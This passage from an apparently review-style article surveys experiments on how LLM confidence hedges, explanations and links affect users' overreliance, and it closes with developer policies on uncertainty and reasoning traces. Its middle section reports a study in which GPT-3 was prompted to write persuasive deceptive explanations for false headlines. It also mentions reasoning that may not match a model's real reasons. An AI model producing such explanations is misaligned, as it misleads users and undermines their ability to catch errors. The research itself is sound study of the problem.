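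The earlier results would lead one to expect roughly this. If users' estimates follow the wording, the wording follows the model's confidence, and that confidence is a fair guide to accuracy, then users' estimates must become a better guide too. The simulation shows that each of these links is strong enough for the method to work. It can't show how people would respond to an assistant that always hedged in this way. They might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

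Confidence marks had a much smaller effect in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Some people saw a high or low confidence mark in one of four designs: a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers marked high-confidence and 3.62 for those marked low-confidence. That 0.15 difference is about as large as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. On average, people rated even the answers marked low-confidence above the middle of the scale.

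Two features of the design may explain the small effect. Three of the four marks appeared below a complete, fluent answer, while the hedges in the other experiments came at the start. Each person also saw only one conversation, so they could not compare a high mark with a low one or learn whether the marks were reliable.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to text labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust and text labels the highest. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault here, since half the conversations contained a wrong answer.

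Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. It fell most after wrong answers marked as high confidence. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen a high-confidence mark and by 0.41 for those who had seen a low one.

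The researchers suggest that cautious confidence marks may therefore be preferable. However, high-confidence marks had raised trust at the start, so part of the larger fall in trust may just be the loss of that initial gain. And if every answer were labelled "low confidence", the marks would no longer help users decide what to check.

### Whether it leads to better decisions

More accurate beliefs about an answer don't always lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right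 one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores also made trust better calibrated but didn't improve accuracy.

People may do better when they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges, while for the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

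| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, which weakens Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the first-person form works better. For individual answers, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 14 points, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it by only six.

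First-person hedges may have made people more wary of the system as a whole. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw hedges. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system, and more likely than the impersonal group to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's limits rather than to conflicting sources or a hard question.

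The hedges were unrelated to which answers were wrong, so the gain in accuracy must have come from people being more cautious. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But when the AI was right, an impersonal hedge reduced the share of participants' replies that were correct from 94.8% to 83.1%. Hedges that followed the model's real confidence should reduce accuracy less in these cases, but the experiment didn't test them.

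Hedging did not eliminate overreliance. The group without AI was the most accurate, and it used an internet search for 93% of its replies, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers. For these questions, the assistant mostly replaced a better source of information. If the assistant had been right more than half the time, the group without AI might not have been the most accurate.

A single hedge also doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty to 192 people, again with eight medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw a bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each. The third saw individual words shaded in red, darker where the model's token probability was lower.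 A fourth group saw no indication of uncertainty.

More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no information about uncertainty. The bar and the diagram didn't change agreement significantly, but both made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and searched the web less often.

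Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources. But accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups. It ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group without uncertainty marks.

The comparison doesn't isolate the level of detail, because the marks also differed in appearance and in how the researchers estimated the uncertainty, and the diagram also set out arguments. Token probabilities partly reflect doubt about wording, so a reader who sees a drug's name in white and "usually" in red could wrongly take the colors as evidence that the medical claim is safe. With 48 people per group and many outcomes, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

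### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

In all of these experiments, people had to choose or rate an answer. Outside a laboratory, they can also decide that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

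Only some participants could ask the AI for advice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying they didn't know. The table shows the share of "I don't know" replies.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | With AI | Money at stake: without AI | With AI |
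|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: recorded advice, confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: recorded advice, payment reminders | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI, people answered more questions and got fewer right. Across experiments 2 to 4, when no money was at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one, because the number of right answers would not have fallen if the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge.

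Experiment 2 also measured people's confidence in their own replies on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Fewer people said "I don't know" when they had AI, but that explains only part of the difference. Even if every "I don't know" reply had a confidence of zero, the other replies without AI would average only about 36.

Participants did somewhat better when they could earn or lose money. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right with AI (17% instead of 10% in experiment 2). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" replies, but they found no sign of this. The AI still had a large effect when money was at stake. In experiment 3, participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it, judging from the figures.

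The assistant's advice on the engineered questions was wrong, so the experiments show that people can adopt an assistant's error, feel sure of it, and lose the doubt that would have protected them, even when they hadn't asked for advice. If the advice had been good, accepting it would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" replies would have been no cause for concern.

But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. If they believed an assistant is usually right about films, answering was reasonable. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, it's worth answering if you're more than 50% confident, and participants with AI reported about 75% confidence. On this view, they followed a sensible rule but overestimated the AI's accuracy on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue instead that a fluent answer may lower the threshold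 at which people feel they know enough to reply. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

The experiments also don't show how often AI leads people into errors in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest of the six questions, but they were often right on the others. If participants had accepted advice from one of those models as readily, their accuracy could have been well above 27.5%. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" replies fall as much when the advice is usually right. In that case, a fall would be harder to criticise, although the remaining errors might be harder to notice.

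The count of "I don't know" replies should also be read with care because it included blank replies and random typing. The base pay was 30 pence, so some people without AI may have skipped a question to save effort. People with AI had less reason to skip because they could get an answer with one click. This could explain part of the fall in "I don't know" replies, but not the fall in right answers.

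The experiments also didn't vary how confident the AI sounded. Participants who asked for help saw a brief answer that the model had been instructed to produce, with no added hedge or confidence level. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an opening such as "I'm not sure, but" made people more cautious, but they still had to answer yes or no. No one has tested whether the same words would lead people to answer "I don't know" again.

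## Experiments on whether explanations help users catch errors

Assistants usually give reasons for their answers, and many designers have hoped that these reasons would help users notice wrong answers. For example, if an assistant says two tablets are safe together because the body breaks them down by different routes, the user can look up that claim. But the reason may only make the answer more convincing. To separate these effects, researchers have to record how people respond to both right and wrong answers.

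### Why trust ratings are not enough

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour. A person who accepts a wrong answer overrelies on the assistant, regardless of how much they trust it. Trust ratings can miss overreliance because people also accept answers just to save time.

A single acceptance rate can also mislead. Suppose explanations raise the share of answers that users accept from 70% to 90%, whether or not the answers are right. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, users without explanations correctly accept 56 and correctly reject 6, for a total of 62 correct judgments. With explanations, they correctly accept 72 and correctly reject 2, for a total of 74. Their overall accuracy improves, but they catch only two of the 20 errors instead of six. If only half of the answers were right,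 users would judge 50 correctly with or without explanations.

Most of the experiments below use an assistant that is wrong on 40% to 50% of the questions, far more often than current assistants are on ordinary ones. This gives researchers enough wrong answers to analyze, but if explanations lead users to accept more answers, right or wrong, the effect looks worse than it would in everyday use.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether an assistant's answers came with a good justification. Explanations received an average rating of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

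Many people also misunderstand what an AI's explanations represent. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was trained to give answers that look like explanations.

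### The argument that explanations must be checkable

A reason can persuade people even if it adds no information. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a person asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. For small requests, people agreed more often when the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as "because I have to make copies". When the person had many pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The experiment is a loose precedent for AI explanations, because they usually contain some facts.

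Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of AI advice on two tasks, judging whether reviews were positive and answering logic questions. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had a better result with mazes, where the AI highlighted a path that participants could follow to see whether it worked.

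Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the Bansal study, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that such results differ because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the answer. Without the highlighted path, a person has to solve a maze to verify that it has an exit. With it, they only need to trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They can accept the AI's good answers quickly and save their effort for the mazes it gets wrong. Together they can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

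Many problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Most explanations of AI decisions don't make checking so easy. An AI that rates a film review as positive might highlight "the special effects wowed me" and miss the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible. The highlighted phrase is a sensible reason for the rating, so a reader who looks only at the highlights would probably accept the error.

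An explanation can also make it easier to confirm a right answer than to rule out a wrong one. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no exit. Similarly, an answer may be right even if its explanation contains a mistake, so a reader who finds a mistake has to solve the problem themselves, as they would have without the explanation.

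To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. They classed the explanations as checkable in five, including the mazes, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but two of them came from the Bansal study, where people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the studies had been published, so knowing the results may have influenced the sorting.

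If they are right, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for a single decision. Suppose the assistant said "yes" to the two tablets because the user sounded hopeful, then quoted the interactions section of the patient leaflet as its reason. The quotation didn't produce the answer, but the user can compare it with the leaflet in the box. A complete and accurate list of the model's internal numbers would be faithful, but the user couldn't check it.

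### Explanations and links for factual questions

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues used an invented assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was wrong on half of them. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real web pages, some with both, and some with neither. The researchers generated Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

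| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on the half with right answers and the half with wrong answers. With no explanation or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer.

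Explanations made users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer that already had links raised acceptance from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the links' benefit.

An explanation might still be worth adding for a more accurate assistant. Compared with links alone, links with an explanation raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, adding an explanation would improve users' overall accuracy for any assistant that was right more than about 57% of the time. Users would still notice fewer of the assistant's errors, which may outweigh the gain if the errors are dangerous.

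The benefit of links fits the checkability argument, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if links were present but unopened. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who did were more careful. They also spent longer on a question when they opened a link, at 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

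Kim and colleagues found that all the links were genuine and relevant, and that the pages tended to be accurate. Real assistants sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Such unreliable citations could make users worse at catching errors, because several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The difference is sizeable, but the contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, which may have differed in other ways. The checkability argument also has a limit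 here, because people still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though anyone could have checked those explanations by comparing two sentences.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six answers each, with step-by-step reasoning that was either correct or flawed. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. In their example of flawed reasoning, the assistant first places Miami in California, then correctly answers that it isn't on the American West Coast.

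Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers that closed with a sentence expressing certainty, 91% of those with no such sentence, and 84% of those that closed with a sentence expressing doubt. So people noticed some of the flaws, but the closing sentence influenced them at least as much as the quality of the reasoning.

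If the other questions followed the Miami example, the assistant's answers were all correct and only its reasons were wrong, so rejecting an answer because of a flawed reason would have been a mistake. In that case, the experiment measured how bad reasons affect users' acceptance of correct answers, but not how often users accept wrong ones.

### Explanations that argue for a false claim

Training on human ratings can make models better at defending wrong answers, as earlier sections described. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how such arguments affect readers. They had GPT-3, an older model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because…" for false news headlines and "This is FALSE because…" for true ones. They called these completions deceptive explanations.

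The experiment had 1,192 participants. Each person rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the AI's verdict and could change the rating. One group saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and the other also saw an explanation. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the harm came from the verdict, but the explanation increased it by more than 40% in both cases.

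Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. That comparison wasn't in their registered plan, and the difference may partly reflect what people believed at the start. Someone who already leans towards the truth can move only a little further towards it after an honest explanation, but much further away from it after a deceptive one.

After reading deceptive explanations, people who rated their knowledge of a headline's topic highly believed false headlines more than others did. Scores on a short test of whether people stop to reflect on a tempting answer didn't predict who resisted the explanations.

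Logically invalid explanations led to less belief in false headlines than valid ones did, by 0.35 points. For true headlines, the difference wasn't statistically significant. An explanation counted as invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. For example, one explanation supported a headline about a news channel's plans to expand by saying that the channel backed Donald Trump, which could be true whether or not it planned to expand. A reader can spot a gap in an argument without knowing whether its facts are correct, so the effect on false headlines also fits the checkability argument.

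At least one of the trivia items was mislabeled. The study classed "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange so that it is easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange. The results above concern only the headlines, which the researchers checked with guidance from a professional fact-checker.

Explanations can have this effect without being deceptive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make real predictions and explain them in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants judged either whether people in old census data earned more than a certain amount or whether students would pass a course. For each person, they saw a table of facts and the model's prediction, with or without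 an explanation. They learned the right answer after each decision.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the model's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extreme style didn't increase this further. The extreme style also made people slower to decide, even though the timer started only after the explanation had finished appearing.

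Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately to see why greater reliance on a fairly accurate model hadn't improved people's accuracy. Without explanations, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but the main result is what Fok and Weld would predict. A student's study time and number of absences don't determine whether they pass, so an explanation based on them can't let a reader confirm the prediction.

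### Exam problems that participants couldn't check

All of these explanations argued for one answer. An assistant could also give the case against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026) tested this with participants who had a high-school education. They judged answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation in mathematics, physics or chemistry but couldn't solve the problem themselves.

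The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers. Each participant saw eight of them, half right and half wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, and the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it, all written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

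The study reports precision and recall for each group. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

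| What participants saw | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The study also directly reports the share of wrong answers that users accepted, and these figures differ from the calculated ones by at most slightly over one percentage point. The reported shares for the trace and answer-only groups are nearly equal, at 54.0% and 54.2%.

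The study's summary is stronger than these numbers support. It describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and says only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and hardly any more of the wrong ones, and they judged as many answers correctly as the group that saw both sides. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, the trace group did slightly better, judging 58.9% of answers correctly, against 56.7% for the two-sided group.

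The study's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, doesn't support the summary either. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation.

The differences may also be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. With samples of that size, two groups would need to differ by roughly 14 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard, even if every judgment came from a different person. The gap between seeing both sides and seeing only the answer was about seven points, and the gap between the two-sided and one-sided versions was about 11. The study reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

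The two-sided format is still worth testing further, because that group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. Its weakness may be the quality of the objections. In the study's example, the answer to a calculus problem is correct, so the case against it has no real error to identify and mostly lists slips that somebody could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one-half. Such objections could apply to almost any calculation, so they may make readers cautious without helping them judge the answer.

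Other evidence suggests that showing both sides isn't enough by itself. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, a diagram of arguments for and against the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy, and it reduced checking.

Participants found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet DeepSeek-V3 wrote those arguments with access only to the question and R1's answer. The traces may be imperfect records of R1's reasoning, but they were the only explanations R1 wrote while working on the problem.

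### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Explanations improved accuracy most clearly in an experiment with logic questions, after the same researchers had found no benefit with visual puzzles. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first used puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The 27 participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation, and could change their own answer at each stage. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map showing which parts of the image had affected a specialised vision model's answer.

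People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61), but the explanation raised it to 3.81.

A second puzzle experiment compared separate groups of 20 people, using an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. People without the AI got 24.6% right. Those with it got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between people who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a paragraph, a heat map or probabilities for each option.

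Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, or how often a person rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one. The rate was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI (p = 0.055). The groups also saw different puzzles and different models, because the researchers chose each group's ten puzzles so that the AI would get six right. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how hard those particular errors were to recover from.

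The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. GPT-5 supplied the answers and explanations and was again right on six of the ten questions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
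| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone, a statistically significant difference. Only the group that saw these explanations was more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%. The evidence on error recovery is less clear because the paper reports exactly the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

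The prompt may explain much of the gain. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a short explanation of every answer option, covering what the option meant and how it related to the argument, and showed participants the unedited output. Participants could then compare the case for GPT-5's choice with its comments on the alternatives. Fok and Weld had made a similar prediction about mazes with three exits. They argued that if the question is which exit is nearest, a path to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, but paths to all three would let a person compare them.

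The explanations may also have helped people understand the questions. The participants were science and engineering students recruited through university mailing lists. They were paid in shekels, which suggests that at least some were recruited in Israel. The researchers required adequate English but didn't test it. A plain restatement of each option could help someone reading a difficult argument in a second language, whether or not it revealed an error.

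The puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different models and explanations of different quality, so the task alone can't account for the difference in results. The LSAT experiment had only ten questions and 20 people per group, so a larger study could easily find a gain of a different size.

### How well the checkability argument fits

The LSAT result partly fits the argument, because a logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a reader can test an explanation against the text. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, a participant has to match a sentence about shapes and positions to the picture, which may take as much effort as looking for the pattern.

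But the expert explanations for the same LSAT questions raised accuracy by only seven points. They should have helped more if participants only needed to be able to compare an explanation with the text. One possible reason they didn't is that each participant seems, from the description of that condition, to have seen an expert's argument for only one option. An experiment could test this by giving one group GPT-5's explanation of only its chosen option and another group its explanations of all the options.

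The exam problems are harder to explain with this argument. The researchers chose participants who supposedly couldn't verify the answers, so no explanation should have helped much. Yet the group with the reasoning trace accepted more right answers without accepting many more wrong ones. This difference may be chance, or the participants may have been able to check more than the researchers intended. A long trace can also contain signs of trouble, such as repeated changes of direction, that help a reader who can't follow the mathematics. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 56% when they found it helpful.

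A stronger test would measure how much effort it takes to check each explanation before anyone sees the results. Researchers could time one group solving each question alone and another checking a supplied explanation, then see whether explanations reduce overreliance most on the questions where checking saves the most time. Without this measure, they could too easily decide that an explanation was checkable because it reduced overreliance.

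People may not check an assistant's reasoning even when they can ask about any step that looks doubtful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss questions about physics, probability, logic and facts for up to five minutes with an assistant that had been assigned a side to argue. Conversations persuaded people more than a bare statement of the assistant's answer did. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant only a limited advantage, and only when people had been confident in their original answers.

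Participants learned to discount a consistently wrong assistant only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, consistently right assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that being able to question an assistant doesn't replace finding out whether it was right. Outside an experiment, users may find out late or not at all. The user who takes the two tablets and feels fine has some evidence that the "yes" was right, but still doesn't know whether the reason given for it was correct.

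## What deployed assistants show and what users do with it

Researchers chose what people saw beside an answer in the experiments, but in everyday use the developer chooses. A person who asks ChatGPT about two tablets will normally see no confidence figure. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, an assistant should express doubt in ordinary words and avoid percentages unless the user or an app's developer asks for them. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to the rule on percentages.

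### What appears beside an answer

Warren and colleagues describe source links as a common feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT can search the web by default and cite what it finds, but without a search it answers from what it learned in training. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT can invent citations and sound confident when it is wrong, and advises users to open the links when accuracy matters.

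ChatGPT also has a general disclaimer that users should check important facts. The disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it can't help users decide which answers to check. A model that always states 70% confidence has the same problem.

Barrett (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, let users switch between alternative answers and had a "Google it" button for looking things up. These features offered a rough substitute for a confidence level. Comparing the alternatives resembles the research method of asking a model the same question many times.

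Users who want to know why an assistant gave an answer may see a summary of its reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, the company doesn't expose the raw reasoning trace, but developers can request a summary of it. The guide's example question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes this as a well-known fact, then mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. It is mostly about how to word the answer, which is one plain sentence.

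A summary can also leave things out on purpose. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing raw traces to users, because traces may contain harmful content or the developer's private instructions. It recommends a summary like ChatGPT's, in which a second model blocks harmful material. In 2025, OpenAI began showing longer summaries for its o3-mini model. A spokesperson said the company also simplified complicated explanations and translated them into the user's language, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. If a summary doesn't mention the user's hopeful phrasing, the trace may have left it out, or the summariser may have dropped it.

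### What happens when a user asks "why?"

If a user gets a "yes" and then asks why the tablets are safe together, the explanation depends partly on whether the model still has access to its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 did not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, so they had to explain the "yes" from the visible messages alone, much as an onlooker would. GPT-5.6 models receive their earlier reasoning by default when it is available. These are the defaults for developers, and ChatGPT may work differently.

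Access to the trace could make a model's explanations more accurate, but the *Model Spec* lists the hidden trace among the private information that a model should not reveal without permission, even in a paraphrase that would let somebody reconstruct it. So the model has to write a separate explanation, which the user can't compare with the trace.

Sometimes the real reason is confidential. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs its customer-service assistant to refuse refunds and to sound sympathetic. The assistant may tell customers that it can't authorise refunds, but not that it has instructions to be sympathetic. A customer who asked about its tone could not get a full explanation, however well the model understood its own behaviour. OpenAI's general rule is that an assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie. The assistant also should not silently follow instructions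 in a way that misleads the user, unless those instructions are explicitly marked as confidential.

### How developers want assistants to express doubt

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The warning should be clearer when the uncertainty is greater or the consequences are more serious. OpenAI also discourages needless hedging, as in its example about MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a standard formula computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the assistant should state it without a caveat. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right answer counts as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is much less common, so the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it.

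To follow these examples, a model has to distinguish a hash it has memorised from one it would be making up. Models differed a lot in this kind of ability in the calibration tests.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer, but doesn't give them numerical values. The table assumes that a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8 and no answer 0. It uses two invented sets of penalties for wrong answers and shows which response has the highest expected score under each.

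| Stakes | Hedged error | Confident error | Decline to answer | Hedge | Answer without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 | −2 | Below 56% | 56–83% | Above 83% |
| High | −3 | −6 | Below 79% | 79–94% | Above 94% |

An assistant that is 90% sure should state a film director's name flatly but hedge about a drug dose. "I think" would then mean a 56–83% chance of being right in one conversation and 79–94% in another, so to interpret it the user has to know how serious the assistant thought an error would be.

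Anthropic puts more weight on sincerity. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also asks for the reasoning Claude writes before an answer to reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. When a doubt makes no practical difference, OpenAI's rule of thumb would let the assistant leave it out, while Anthropic's standard would still rule out sounding surer than the model is.

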